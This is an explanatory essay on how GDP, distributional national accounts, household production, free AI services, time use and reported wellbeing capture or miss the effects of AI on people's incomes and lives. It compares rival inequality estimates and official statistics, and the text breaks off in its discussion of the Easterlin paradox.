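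Even the profits that do reach households may take a long time to get there. Lichtenberg mentions the "Engels' pause", the economist Robert Allen's name for the decades around 1800 when British output per head rose while wages stagnated. Allen thinks a similar pause began in Britain and America in the early 1970s.

The blogger aleximas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, gives a useful model of when lost wages would shrink output. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive, and owners spend 20 cents. If labour's share of income is 60%, households together spend 62 cents of each dollar (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2). They also spend a fixed amount regardless of income, 38 in this example, and there is no investment. Output must equal spending:

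Y = 38 + 0.62Y, so Y = 100

AI then cuts labour's share to 5%, and households spend only 23.5 cents of each dollar. Cheaper goods raise the fixed amount to 40, but output still falls to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52, which leaves much of the machines' capacity idle.

Investment could fill the gap. In a second version, firms invest 15% of output at first, and the fixed amount that fits the published results is 23. After automation, households would buy only 46.5 of an output of 100, so firms would have to invest the other 53.5. If firms kept investing 15% of output, output would fall to about 37.

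| | Before automation | After, if investment fills the gap | After, if investment stays at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 85 | 46.5 | 31.8 |
| Investment | 15 | 53.5 | 5.6 |
| Output | 100 | 100 | 37.4 |

aleximas considers investment above 50% of output unrealistic unless firms find many more profitable projects, and doubts that output would actually shrink. Owners would probably find new things to want, automation would take time, and governments could give people a stake in capital through a public fund like Alaska's. These are reasonable objections to the third column, but some of them depend on political choices that nobody can take for granted.

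The second column resembles the example economy in Year 10, where investment is 60% of GDP. Firms there make most of their sales to other firms that are expanding, so a loss of confidence could move the economy from the second column to the third.

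## Tracing income to actual people

In Year 10 of the example economy, companies keep 50 in profit after depreciation. The sector accounts record this as corporate saving, but distributional national accounts assign it to the shareholders. Distributional accounts divide all national income among individuals so that economists can measure growth for each income group. National income is NDP plus net income from abroad, so it equals NDP in an economy without foreign ties.

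### How economists assign the income

Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2018) produced the best-known American accounts of this kind in *Distributional National Accounts*. They wanted the incomes of all groups to add up to national income, but tax returns captured only about 70% of it in the late 1970s and about 60% by 2014.

The researchers start with a large sample of individual tax returns and split each married couple's income equally. For adults who don't file a return, they add records from a Census Bureau survey. They then add pay that workers don't receive as cash. They calculate payroll taxes from the legal rates, and use the survey to estimate how many workers at each wage level have health insurance and pension contributions.

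Capital income is harder to trace, because only about a third of it appears on tax returns. To assign retained earnings, Piketty and colleagues estimate each person's shareholdings from the dividends and capital gains on their return, then multiply by the average rate of profit on all shares. In Year 10 companies pay 30 in dividends and keep 50, so a person with 1% of the shares receives 0.3 in cash and is assigned another 0.5 that the companies keep.

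This rule would go wrong if rich people avoided tax by choosing companies that pay no dividends. Piketty and colleagues checked this with the tax returns of people who died in 1976, when the top tax rate was 70%. The richest 0.1% still earned dividends of 4.7% on their shares, close to the average of 5.1%, and estate data since 1995 show a similar pattern. The rule may suit AI companies less well. If a private laboratory makes a profit but pays no dividend, and its founders sell no shares, their tax returns do not show what they own. The method would then assign the laboratory's profit to people who hold other shares.

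Pensions count as income when a retired person receives them, and contributions are subtracted from workers' incomes. After-tax income is pretax income minus all taxes plus all government spending. The accounts assign cash benefits to the people entitled to them, and assign each person on a public health programme the programme's average cost per person. They divide spending on defence, policing, roads and schools among everyone in proportion to disposable income, because economists know little about who benefits from most of it.

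| United States | Pretax share, 2014 | After-tax share, 2014 | Pretax growth, 1980–2014 | After-tax growth, 1980–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 50% | 12.5% | 19.3% | 1% | 21% |
| Middle 40% | 40.4% | 41.6% | 42% | 49% |
| Top 10% | 47.0% | 39.1% | 121% | 113% |
| Top 1% | 20.2% | 15.7% | 204% | 194% |
| All adults | 100% | 100% | 61% | 61% |

The growth figures are per adult and adjusted for inflation. GDP alone would not have shown that half of all adults had almost no growth in pretax income for 34 years.

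The after-tax figures depend heavily on the rule for dividing public goods among people. Public goods came to about 18% of national income in 2014, or roughly $11,600 per adult. By a rough calculation, the average adult in the bottom half gets about $4,500 of that under the proportional rule. An equal split would give that adult the full $11,600 and raise the bottom half's share of after-tax income from 19% to about 25%. The bottom half paid about as much in taxes as it received in cash benefits, so its gain from government came from health care and public goods, valued at what they cost to provide.

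### Why two teams disagree about the top 1%

In *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024), Auten and Splinter also distributed national income but found much less inequality. Auten worked at the US Treasury and Splinter at Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation. The after-tax shares below come from Brookings' *Measuring income inequality*.

| | Piketty and colleagues | Auten and Splinter |
|---|---|---|
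| Top 1% share before tax, 2014 | 20% | 14% |
| Top 1% share after tax, 1960 | 9% | 8% |
| Top 1% share after tax, 2019 | 15% | 9% |
| Real pretax income of the bottom half, 1979–2019 | Almost unchanged | Up by more than a third |

Auten and Splinter published the effect of each adjustment on the pretax share of the top 1%. Each row includes the adjustments above it.

| Top 1% share of income | 1960 | 2019 |
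|---|---|---|
| Income on tax returns, with capital gains | 9.0% | 19.4% |
| After removing capital gains and correcting the returns and income groups | 8.1% | 15.4% |
| Adding income kept in trusts and estates | 8.3% | 15.6% |
| Adding retained earnings | 10.6% | 16.3% |
| Adding business taxes and a correction for inflation | 11.7% | 16.7% |
| Adding income hidden from the tax authorities | 11.4% | 16.3% |
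| Adding homeowners' imputed rent, payroll taxes and benefits paid by employers | 10.9% | 14.6% |
| Adding income in retirement accounts | 11.2% | 14.8% |
| Adding sales taxes, nonprofit income and other items | 10.3% | 13.8% |

Counting retained earnings raised the top share by 2.3 percentage points in 1960 but by only 0.7 in 2019. In 1960 the top rate of personal income tax was 91%, so rich owners had reason to leave profits inside their companies. A 1986 reform cut the top personal rate below the corporate rate, and many businesses changed to legal forms whose profits appear directly on their owners' returns. Tax returns therefore exaggerate how much the top share rose. If AI companies began to keep much more of their profits, tax returns would understate the rise.

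Auten and Splinter attribute 2.0 points of the gap of about 6 points in 2014 to business income hidden from the tax authorities, 1.0 to retirement income and 0.7 to corporate taxes. They think their rivals counted money that savers had merely moved between retirement accounts.

Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2024) reported an error in Auten and Splinter's treatment of depreciation, in a comment also called *Income Inequality in the United States*. Suppose a partnership earns $100 million before depreciation and buys $60 million of equipment that will last ten years. Tax law may let it deduct the whole $60 million at once, which leaves taxable income of $40 million. National accountants deduct only $6 million and record $94 million. The $54 million difference appears on nobody's tax return, so economists have to decide who earned it.

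American partnerships had $411 billion of this extra depreciation in 2019. According to Piketty and colleagues, Auten and Splinter's computer code assigned most such income to sole proprietors, such as farmers and Uber drivers, instead of to partners. The top 1% earn about 80% of taxable partnership income but only 15% of taxable income from sole proprietorships. Correcting this and a smaller error of the same kind would raise the top 1%'s share by nearly 2 percentage points in 2019 and by almost nothing before the 1980s.

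Tax evasion is harder to settle. Random audits find only about a third of the income that the tax authorities believe people hide, so researchers have to guess who hid the rest. Auten and Splinter assign 16% of all hidden income to the top 1%. For 2001, they assign it 19%, while an earlier study assigned it 27%. In *Comment on "Income Inequality in the United States"*, Iselin and Reck (2024) argue that Auten and Splinter's results depend on their assumption about what auditors miss. According to Piketty and colleagues, Iselin and Reck estimate that this assumption understates the rise in the top share between 1962 and 2014 by about half a percentage point.

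Splinter had defended the audit method before these comments appeared. In a response included in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), he wrote that both sides read the audits as implying little change in top shares, but that his critics' own method raised recent shares by about 1.5 points.

The depreciation criticism is the more convincing of the two, because tax records show who owns partnerships, whereas nobody can observe undetected evasion. Accepting it would put Auten and Splinter's 2019 pretax share near 16%. The remaining gap reflects choices that more data may never settle. Clarke and Kopczuk (2025), in *Measuring Income and Income Inequality*, do not choose between the two series and instead describe a trade-off. Tax returns show what individuals received but cover a shrinking part of national income, and assigning the rest to people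 requires contestable assumptions. Kopczuk told The Economist, in *Why economists are at war over inequality*, that the two series give "(wide) bounds" for the truth.

Both sides find that the top 1%'s share of income before tax rose after 1980. Auten and Splinter's later update, quoted in Unassuming Economist's *Income Inequality in the United States*, shows the top 1%'s share rising another percentage point since 2019, both before and after tax.

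### The official figures for 2025

BEA's own *Distribution of Personal Income* covers personal income, which includes government benefits but leaves out the profits companies keep. It divides households into fifths after adjusting for their size. BEA (2026) released the latest figures in June, with an experimental estimate for 2025.

| Households by income | Share, 2024 | Share, 2025 (estimate) | Growth in 2025, before inflation |
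|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 5.3% | 5.2% | 4.1% |
| Second fifth | 9.5% | 9.6% | 5.8% |
| Middle fifth | 13.4% | 13.4% | 5.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 19.0% | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Highest fifth | 52.8% | 52.7% | 4.6% |

In 2025, the lowest fifth's income grew by 1.5% after inflation, against 2.1% for all households, according to Equitable Growth (2026), a Washington research group. The highest fifth's income also grew more slowly than average, which does not suggest that gains went mainly to the top, though a group that broad could hide larger gains among the richest households. In 2024, the top tenth's share of income matched its record, according to Equitable Growth's *U.S. income data for 2024*. BEA gives only a range for the top 1% in 2024 because the tax data it needs are not ready.

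To estimate 2025 early, BEA used machine learning to find how the distribution had moved with the national totals in earlier years. This should work well as long as the old relationships hold. If AI suddenly lowered office workers' pay and raised dividends, the totals for wages and dividends would show it quickly, but the model might assign the changes to the wrong households until tax returns arrived.

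Estimates produced even faster need stronger assumptions. Personal income was 0.76% lower in May 2026 than six months earlier, and Equitable Growth's *Personal Income in the United States nudges up in May* uses the 2024 distribution to estimate what this meant for each income group. That method misses any change since 2024 in how a given type of income is divided among households. Piketty and colleagues also direct readers to quarterly and monthly series that update their own accounts.

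None of these figures follow the same people over time. Larrimore and Splinter found in *Income Mobility of the Top One Percent* that about a third of the top 1% have left it after one year and two-thirds after ten. If the top 1%'s income doubles in a decade, most of its original members may have gained much less.

### Income that belongs to people by construction

Distributional accounts add the 50 of retained earnings to the 80 that households receive in cash in Year 10, for a total of 130, which equals NDP. The accounts therefore show that all net output reached somebody. The result would be the same if companies kept 90 and paid out 40, because the method assigns every dollar of profit to an owner.

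Suppose the richest tenth of people own 90% of the shares and earn 30% of the wages.

| | Year 1 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash income of the richest tenth | 36 | 42 |
| Cash income of everyone else | 44 | 38 |
| Retained earnings assigned to the richest tenth | 9 | 45 |
| Retained earnings assigned to everyone else | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 90 | 130 |

Distributional accounts would show the richest tenth's income rising from 45 to 87 while everyone else's fell from 45 to 43. GDP and corporate saving lack this valuable information. But the accounts would also show people's total income growing by 44%, although they consumed 80 in both years and their personal income, as BEA measures it, stayed at 80. Publishing the two income totals side by side would show how much of the growth depends on the imputation.

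Economists have good reason to count retained earnings as income. Most tax economists use Robert Haig's 1921 definition of income, which is the money value of "the net accretion to one's economic power" over a period. If a company keeps $50 per share and invests it well, its shareholders own more valuable shares and are better off than if the company had lost the money. Leaving retained earnings out would also let owners make inequality appear to fall just by cancelling a dividend.

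Whether the shareholder's economic power grows by $50 depends partly on the share price. If the company spends the $50 on servers that investors expect to earn little, the share might rise by only $20. The accounts still record $50 of income because they leave out changes in share prices. One owner can sell shares to raise cash, but owners as a group cannot consume more that way.

Each dollar of retained earnings attributed to an owner counts as the same imputed income, however much control the owner has over it. The owner of a family bakery can stop buying ovens and take the profit home. A worker whose pension fund holds a thousand companies can't make that choice for them, though the worker will eventually spend the pension. Someone with non-voting shares in an AI company has a claim on whatever it pays out but no say over whether it pays anything.

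Some assets have no individual owner who could spend the income. A family trust may keep its income until a child turns 30, which only delays the benefit. A foundation that owns a company may be required to spend its income on a cause and forbidden to pay it to any private person. The company's profits help people if the foundation pays for vaccines, but not if its charter lets it reinvest them indefinitely. The accounts must still assign the foundation's income to somebody, as Auten and Splinter do for nonprofits in their last step.

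State funds, such as Alaska's or the one in the United Arab Emirates that aleximas mentions, raise the same difficulty. Alaska sends residents a yearly payment, which is cash income by any measure. If a fund reinvested all its profits, distributional accounts could still credit residents with them, perhaps in proportion to the taxes they pay and the benefits they receive, as Piketty and colleagues do with government deficits.

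Companies can also own one another. Suppose two automated firms each hold 99% of the other's shares, and people hold the remaining 1% of each. If h is the part of each firm that belongs to people, directly or through the other firm, then h = 0.01 + 0.99h, so h = 1. By this reasoning people own both firms in full and should receive all the imputed income, even though the firms hold 99% of each other's votes. Company law in many countries restricts such arrangements, which is one reason they are uncommon. An accountant who looked only at the final owners would not notice if these arrangements became more common.

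### The share of companies that humans own

In August 2026 Sahil Sharma proposed a model in which human welfare depends on the share of companies that humans own. If companies' returns equal their growth and human owners spend 3% of their wealth a year, this share halves in about 23 years.

The calculation is short. Let s be the human share, r the rate of return, g the growth rate of all companies' value and c the part of their wealth that human owners spend each year. Human wealth grows at r − c and total wealth at g, so

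ds/dt = (r − c − g)s

When r equals g, the share shrinks at rate c, and it halves after ln 2 ÷ 0.03, or 23.1 years. The result is sensitive to small changes in the rates.

| Return minus growth | Owners' spending | Years for the human share to halve |
|---|---|---|
| −2 points | 3% | 14 |
| 0 | 3% | 23 |
| 0 | 1% | 69 |
| +2 points | 3% | 69 |
| +3 points | 3% | Never |

The assumption that returns equal growth needs the most scrutiny. Suppose people own all companies, worth $1,000 billion, and earn 5%, or $50 billion. If they spend $30 billion, only $20 billion is left to reinvest. The companies then grow by 2%, not 5%, and people still own all of them. For growth to match returns, non-human investors must supply the other $30 billion, for instance AI systems investing income that they earn and legally own. The fraction of companies that people own doesn't fall when people sell shares to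 one another, or when a company buys back its shares and cancels them.

A variation makes this explicit. If non-human owners earn the same return and spend nothing, total wealth grows at r − cs, and the equation becomes

ds/dt = −cs(1 − s)

With 3% spending, the human share takes 80 years to fall from 90% to 45%, 37 years to fall from 50% to 25%, and 25 years to fall from 10% to 5%. So the 23-year figure is approximately right only when people own a small share. If they own everything at the start, their share never falls unless non-human wealth comes from some other source.

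Such wealth could have an advantage once it existed. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) argues that firms which pay profits to households may lose out to firms with no effective owner or firms owned by other firms, since these can put everything into growth. This is plausible where money limits growth, but less so where a firm has used up its best opportunities and earns less on reinvestment, which would lower r for owners who never spend.

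People can also buy shares with money from outside their portfolios. If they save enough from wages to buy 1% of all companies each year, the human share in the original equation, with returns equal to growth, settles at a third instead of falling towards zero. This saving would stop if wages collapsed, but a government could replace it by taking 1% of all company shares each year for a public fund. If the fund also spent 3% of its wealth a year, the human share, including the fund, would settle at 25%.

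People can get richer even as their share falls. If owners spend 3% of their holdings a year, and returns and growth are both 10%, then over the same 23 years companies' total value rises about tenfold while the human share halves, so people's holdings rise about fivefold. If returns and growth are both 2%, the same spending exceeds returns, and people's holdings shrink by about a fifth. Sharma's focus on the share makes most sense for things whose supply cannot grow, such as land. If the price of land rises tenfold along with the value of companies, people with five times the wealth can afford half as much land.

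A high human share can be misleading too. People own every company in the example economy, so the share is 100% in Year 10 and would stay at 100% even if consumption never rose above 80. It would also be 100% if one family owned everything. In the third quarter of 2025, the richest 1% of American households held 31.7% of household wealth, about as much as the bottom 90% combined, according to CBS News' *Wealth inequality in America just hit its widest gap*.

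## Unpaid work, free services and time

GDP leaves out most of the benefit when a parent cooks dinner or a free chatbot helps someone write a letter, because nobody pays. The example economy may therefore have served people better than its flat consumption of 80 suggests. If families had halved their housework time between Year 1 and Year 10, the accounts would not show it. Statisticians can try to estimate the monetary value of such benefits or count the hours directly.

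### A household's week, priced two ways

Household production accounts start with time-use diaries. In the American Time Use Survey, interviewers ask people what they did the previous day, activity by activity. The survey collects about 9,000 diaries a year, according to *Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts* (Bridgman, Craig and Kanal, 2022). An activity counts as production if the family could have hired somebody else to do it, which includes cooking and cleaning but not eating or sleeping.

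Statisticians then need an hourly price for the unpaid work. They can use what a paid household worker would earn, called the replacement wage. BEA uses this method, with a wage of $12.71 an hour for 2020. They can also use forgone earnings, which are what family members could have earned in paid jobs during those hours. If a couple does 40 hours of unpaid work a week, and one earns $40 an hour while the other earns $20, the work is worth between $800 and $1,600 in forgone earnings, depending on who does it, but about $508 at BEA's wage.

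| Task | Higher earner's hours | Lower earner's hours | Value at replacement wage | Value at forgone earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 2 | 8 | $127 | $240 |
| Cleaning and laundry | 3 | 5 | $102 | $220 |
| Child care | 6 | 8 | $178 | $400 |
| Shopping and driving | 4 | 4 | $102 | $240 |
| Total | 15 | 25 | $508 | $1,100 |

If the couple swapped hours and the higher earner did 25, the value at forgone earnings would rise to $1,300, although the family would eat the same meals. Few people can get an extra hour of paid work at their usual wage, and a pensioner may have no wage to forgo. Forgone earnings are useful to a couple deciding whether to hire a cleaner, but the replacement wage is a better guide to what the work produced.

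Statisticians who use wages to value unpaid work must choose whose wages to use. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *5 new insights into unpaid care* (2026) values unpaid care in the September quarter of 2025 at A$461 billion using replacement costs and at A$306 billion using the minimum wage.

A professional may also work faster. If a paid cook needed only six hours to make what the couple make in ten, the couple's cooking would be worth $76 instead of $127. Machines cause a similar problem, and Coyle and Poquiz warn that valuing housework by its labour may no longer be adequate as robots take over chores. Suppose a robot costs $11 a week and cuts the couple's cleaning and laundry from eight hours to two. The account would record about $65 less production, although the house is just as clean and the couple have gained six hours.

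The UK's Office for National Statistics values some categories of unpaid work by pricing the output. For laundry, it multiplies the number of washes by a market price per wash, so a robot that saved time would not reduce the measured value.

### The size of unpaid work and its effect on growth

The latest American estimates of the value of unpaid household work agree closely. *Unpaid Household Work* (September 2026), by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, puts it at $5.6 trillion to $6.0 trillion in 2024, or 19% to 20% of GDP. *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics* (Bridgman 2026) puts it at 16% of an extended GDP that includes household production, or about 19% of ordinary GDP. Both estimates rely on the same time-use survey, so their agreement only partly confirms them.

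Unpaid work makes up a larger share of consumption than of GDP, 30% in Bridgman's extended figures, because families produce only services for their own use, while GDP also includes investment and government services. Home cooking is the largest item. Bridgman values it at $2.8 trillion, about half of which is the cost of ingredients.

The British figure is far higher. ONS's *Household Satellite Account, UK*, released in November 2026, values unpaid services at £1.5 trillion in 2024, or 52% of GDP. British families probably don't do nearly three times as much unpaid work as American ones. Part of the gap comes from how the two agencies count travel. ONS includes people driving themselves around, whereas BEA includes only travel for household tasks, such as driving to a supermarket. Transport accounts for £458 billion of the ONS total.

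The two agencies also define child care differently. ONS treats children as receiving unpaid care whenever they are not in school, nursery or other formal care. BEA counts child care only when it is a person's main activity, partly because being on call is usually worth less than active care. In 2019, American parents of children under 13 spent about five hours a day looking after them while mainly doing something else. ONS has also changed which purchases it deducts as inputs, so the fall in its 2023 figure from 61% of GDP in the previous account to 52% does not mean that families are doing less.

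Including unpaid work has usually made growth look slower. In current dollars, US GDP grew by an average of 6.3% a year from 1965 to 2020, and by 6.1% with household production included. Household production fell from 37% of GDP to 25% as more women took paid jobs.

For example, a mother who has been caring for her child might take a job for 30 hours a week at $20 an hour and pay a childminder $12.71 an hour for the same hours. GDP rises by $981 a week, which is her $600 wage plus the childminder's $381. But the childminder replaces care that the mother used to provide, so the extended total, which also counts unpaid care, rises by only $600.

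Including unpaid work has made less difference to measured growth in Britain. GDP grew by 47% in current prices between 2014 and 2023, against 46% with unpaid work included, according to ONS's previous account. ONS also compiles inclusive income, which adds unpaid household services, ecosystem services and other items to GDP (*Inclusive wealth and income accounts, UK*, 2026). Inclusive income per person grew more slowly than GDP per person in 2025, according to Financial News' *ONS halves data lag on broader income measure* (2026).

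During the pandemic, household production had the opposite effect. American real GDP fell sharply in 2020, but Bridgman and colleagues found only a slight fall once they included household production. Much of the difference came from the wage they used to value unpaid work, which rose by 16%, from $10.93 to $12.71, while the hours worked rose by less than 3%, from 300 billion to 308 billion. They adjusted for inflation with a general index of service prices, which rose much less than that wage. They think people at home may really have valued a clean house or child care more, but acknowledge that the pandemic made the estimates less certain.

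Leeds University Business School's *When unpaid cooking, cleaning and child care get a dollar value* reports that including the value of unpaid work reduces measured inequality in the United States, although inequality has still grown since 1965. Single parents' pay rose sharply, but they had less time for work at home, so they made no net progress relative to married parents when the value of that work is included.

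### What the 2025 SNA recommends

The new standard does not add unpaid household services to GDP. UN Statistics Division (2024) lists them as a topic for new chapters that go beyond the main sequence of accounts. A draft of one of those chapters, UN Statistics Division's *Measuring well-being*, treats these services as part of households' material wellbeing, alongside income, health care and housing.

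The United Nations encourages countries to compile extended accounts for such topics, but acknowledges that it cannot enforce any SNA recommendation. It uses the word "standard" for the tables it wants all countries to produce, and these accounts are not among them.

For countries that compile a household account, the standard proposes a breakdown into child care, adult care, nutrition, transport, household management, housework and shopping. It also suggests an extended use table, which shows this unpaid work beside similar market services. Bridgman has produced such a table for the United States, so readers can compare home cooking with restaurant meals.

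The UN Statistics Division proposed valuing unpaid work the way accountants already value other services without a market price, by using the price of an equivalent market service or the sum of costs. This approach favours the replacement wage over forgone earnings, since a cleaner's pay does not depend on what the customer earns. It also excludes any benefit to the family beyond the market price.

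### Pricing a free service

Free AI services also lack prices. According to Coyle and Poquiz, about 15.5 million of OpenAI's estimated 400 million weekly users paid for its standard subscription in May 2025. Household consumption statistics include spending on these subscriptions but do not directly record free use.

Coyle and Poquiz list three possible remedies: recording what the free service costs to provide, valuing it at the price of the paid version, or running experiments to find out what users think it is worth. The results could differ widely. If each of the other 384.5 million users cost $2 a month to serve, the first method would give $9 billion a year. At a subscription price of $20 a month, the second would give $92 billion. But $20 is probably more than the service is worth to most of those users, since they could have subscribed and chose not to.

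*GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) develops the experimental approach. Researchers offer each person a choice between keeping a service for a month and giving it up for a randomly chosen payment. To encourage honest answers, they carry out some participants' choices. If half of users keep the service when offered $40, its median value is $40 a month.

Adding up the values of all users gives the consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users minus what they pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the arrival of a new service as a price cut, from a price so high that nobody would have used it to the price people actually pay, which may be zero. GDP-B adds the resulting gain in consumer surplus to conventional GDP growth. They estimated that counting Facebook alone would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth after its launch in 2004.

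Collis and Brynjolfsson applied the idea to generative AI in a 2025 article for *The Wall Street Journal*. American users wanted an average of $98 to go without it for a month. Multiplying this by 82 million adult users and 12 months gives about $97 billion for 2024, or 0.3% of GDP. The figure need not grow as fast as AI's capabilities. Conversable Economist points out that users may value each gain in speed and power less than the one before.

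A user who would want $98 to give up a chatbot can't spend that surplus on rent, and might refuse to pay even $20 to keep the chatbot. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to keep it, partly because their income limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, the median American wanted about $17,500 a year to give up search engines. Adding such sums to household income would make poor families with internet access look far better off than they are.

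The valuations also depend on which alternatives people still have. Someone might give up one chatbot for $5 a month because another is free, but want $100 to give up all of them. Adding up separate values for each chatbot would miss most of that total. Bread and water also provide enormous surpluses that GDP excludes, so comparing a chatbot's surplus with a bakery's sales would be misleading. The approach is more reliable for measuring changes, such as the gain from a new service.

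Social media is hard to value because people may want a lot of money to leave it only because their friends are staying. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which American students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave. A valuation based only on the $59 would count TikTok as a benefit to people who would prefer that everyone left. A chatbot that people use alone should be less prone to this problem, although a worker may feel forced to use one because colleagues do.

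### "Dark output"

The research firm SemiAnalysis argues in *AI Dark Output* that GDP could miss most of what AI does for firms as well as households. The title refers to valuable work by AI that economic statistics omit or badly distort. Some of it replaces paid human work, and the rest is work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

Legal services are an example of paid work being replaced. Suppose 100 families need wills. Lawyers charge $150 for each of the 90 simple wills and $600 for each of the 10 complicated ones. A chatbot then produces the simple ones for 50 cents each.

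| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wills | 100 | 100 |
| Spending on lawyers | $19,500 | $6,000 |
| Spending on the chatbot | $0 | $45 |
| Average lawyer's fee | $195 | $600 |

GDP falls by $13,455 until the families spend their savings on something else. Real output should not fall, because the families have the same wills. But if statisticians used the average fee as the price of a will, they would conclude that prices had tripled and lawyers' real output had fallen by 90%. If they instead compared fees for the same type of will, they would correctly find that lawyers' prices had not changed. They would still record a 69% fall in lawyers' real output, and would miss the gain to families unless they treated the chatbot's wills as a cheaper version of the same product.

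SemiAnalysis is less convincing about services that firms buy. In its example, a company replaces a $10,000 personnel service with internal work using $10 of AI, and GDP falls by $9,990. This overlooks that the service was an intermediate input. If the company sells $100,000 of goods to households and has no other inputs, its value added rises from $90,000 to $99,990. The supplier's value added falls by $10,000 and the AI provider's rises by $10, assuming neither has suppliers, so GDP stays at $100,000. Almost all of the supplier's lost income becomes profit for its former customer. Nominal GDP would fall only if the company then cut its prices. Households would benefit from those cuts, and a good price index would leave real GDP unchanged.

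Work that nobody would have bought at the old price is harder to value. SemiAnalysis gives the example of a literature review whose cost falls from $2,000 to $2. Suppose a firm that used to commission one review now runs 100, spending $198 on the extra 99. Valuing those 99 at the old cost gives $198,000, but the firm had declined to buy them at that price. If the value of each further review declines in a straight line from $2,000 for the first to $2 for the hundredth, the extra 99 are worth about $98,000. If the nth review is instead worth $2,000 divided by n to the power 1.5, which fits the same two prices, they are worth only about $2,800. The prices and quantities alone are not enough to tell which estimate is right.

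SemiAnalysis's headline figure of $1.5 trillion is the cost of the labour now used for tasks that current AI could plausibly take over. The firm describes it as "exposed labor, not missing output". Most of the evidence it has gathered so far shows AI assisting workers rather than replacing them.

*Time-use and economic activity* (2025) argues that new technology often moves productive tasks from the money economy into households. For example, a family might use a free chatbot to prepare a tax return that an accountant used to do for $300. GDP falls by $300 at first, and the family saves $300 but does three extra hours of work. A household account would value those hours at $38, using BEA's 2020 wage. It would leave out the computer's contribution, because BEA excludes personal computers from household production on the grounds that people also use them for leisure.

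### Counting the hours

Coyle and Poquiz expect AI to sometimes lower measured output while people's lives improve, and they recommend measuring the time AI saves. Hours have an advantage over imputed prices because everyone has 24 of them a day. In recent American surveys, people aged 15 and over averaged about five hours of leisure and about three and a half hours of paid work a day, including weekends and people without jobs.

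Estimates of time spent on unpaid work still depend on how it is defined. GAO found that on a typical day between 2021 and 2024, 87% of people did some household work, for an average of 3.7 hours. Ahmed and Hegewisch (2026), in *Unseen Efforts*, report that women spent 2.5 hours a day on unpaid care in 2024 and men 1.6 hours, a smaller gap than in 2018. These figures include time spent keeping an eye on someone while doing something else. The National Partnership for Women & Families (2026) analysed the 2025 survey in *Americans’ unpaid caregiving is worth more than $1 trillion each year* and put average caregiving time at 234 hours a year, or less than 40 minutes a day.

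There is little evidence so far that AI has given people more free time. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used American time-use diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. The diaries cover only the first year of ChatGPT, and these occupations may differ from others in other ways. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard matched surveys of Danish workers with official records. Chatbot users said they saved about 3% of their working time, but the records showed no significant change in their hours or pay. Both studies predate the AI agents that companies now use. Coyle and Poquiz consider time-use surveys too infrequent and coarse to follow such changes, and suggest adding data from phones and other devices, for instance to track commuting.

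People can also be miserable during an extra hour of free time. Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009) addressed this in *National Time Accounting* with the U-index, the share of time people spend in an unpleasant state. Unlike life-satisfaction surveys, the index uses ratings of particular episodes in a day. People rate how strongly they felt emotions such as happiness, stress and sadness during each episode, which counts as unpleasant if the strongest emotion was negative. The index compares each person's ratings only with one another, so it is not affected if some people rate all emotions higher than others do.

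The next table applies the index to an average adult's week, leaving out 68 hours of sleep and personal care. It assumes people are in an unpleasant state for 30% of paid work, 20% of unpaid work and 10% of leisure.

| | Starting point | Shorter working week | Longer working week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 35 hours | 28 hours | 45 hours |
| Unpaid work | 25 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Leisure | 40 hours | 52 hours | 35 hours |
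| Output per hour of paid work | $40 | $45 | $40 |
| GDP per adult | $1,400 | $1,260 | $1,800 |
| Unpleasant time | 19.5 hours | 17.6 hours | 21.0 hours |

In the second column, AI makes people more productive at work and at home, and they take the gain as free time. GDP falls by 10%, but they have 12 more hours of leisure and less unpleasant time. In the third column, people work 10 more hours for pay and do less unpaid work at home. GDP rises by 29%, but they have less leisure and more unpleasant time. They may still prefer the week in the third column if they need the money, but hours alone don't measure that need.

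The index also misses changes in how an activity feels if researchers keep using old ratings. AI might take over the dullest part of a job, or leave a worker checking its output for mistakes all day, while the hours of paid work stay the same. To detect such changes, researchers would have to keep asking people how those hours felt.

Averages can be just as misleading. Paid work would also average 28 hours if one adult in five lost a 35-hour job and everyone else's hours stayed the same. Average leisure might rise as much as in the second column, but most of the increase would go to people who had lost their pay and did not want the free time. Statisticians could distinguish the two cases by publishing hours and incomes separately for people with and without jobs.

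## Reported wellbeing as a check on growth

A person who loses a 35-hour job gains 35 hours of free time, but only that person can say whether their life is better. In surveys of subjective wellbeing, people report how satisfied they are with life or how they feel. Unlike the U-index, the most widely used question is about life as a whole. Interviewers for the Gallup World Poll, which covers more than 150 countries, ask people to place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best.

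Economists have argued for fifty years about whether people report greater wellbeing during ordinary growth, in which household incomes rise too. Survey answers may therefore be an unreliable way to tell whether growth has stopped benefiting people.

### The Easterlin paradox

The dispute began with *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (Easterlin, 1974), which compiled surveys from 19 countries. Within each country, richer people were happier. In an American poll from December 1970, 56% of people with incomes of at least $15,000 said they were very happy, compared with 29% of those with less than $3,000. In 29 other surveys, the highest-status group was always happier than the lowest.

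Americans became much richer after the Second World War, but growth did not seem to make them lastingly happier. The share who said they were very happy rose for a decade and then fell back.

| US poll | Very happy |
|---|---|
| April 1946 | 39% |
| August 1948 | 43% |
| November 1952 | 47% |
| March 1957 | 53% |
| July 1963 | 47% |
| December 1970 | 43% |

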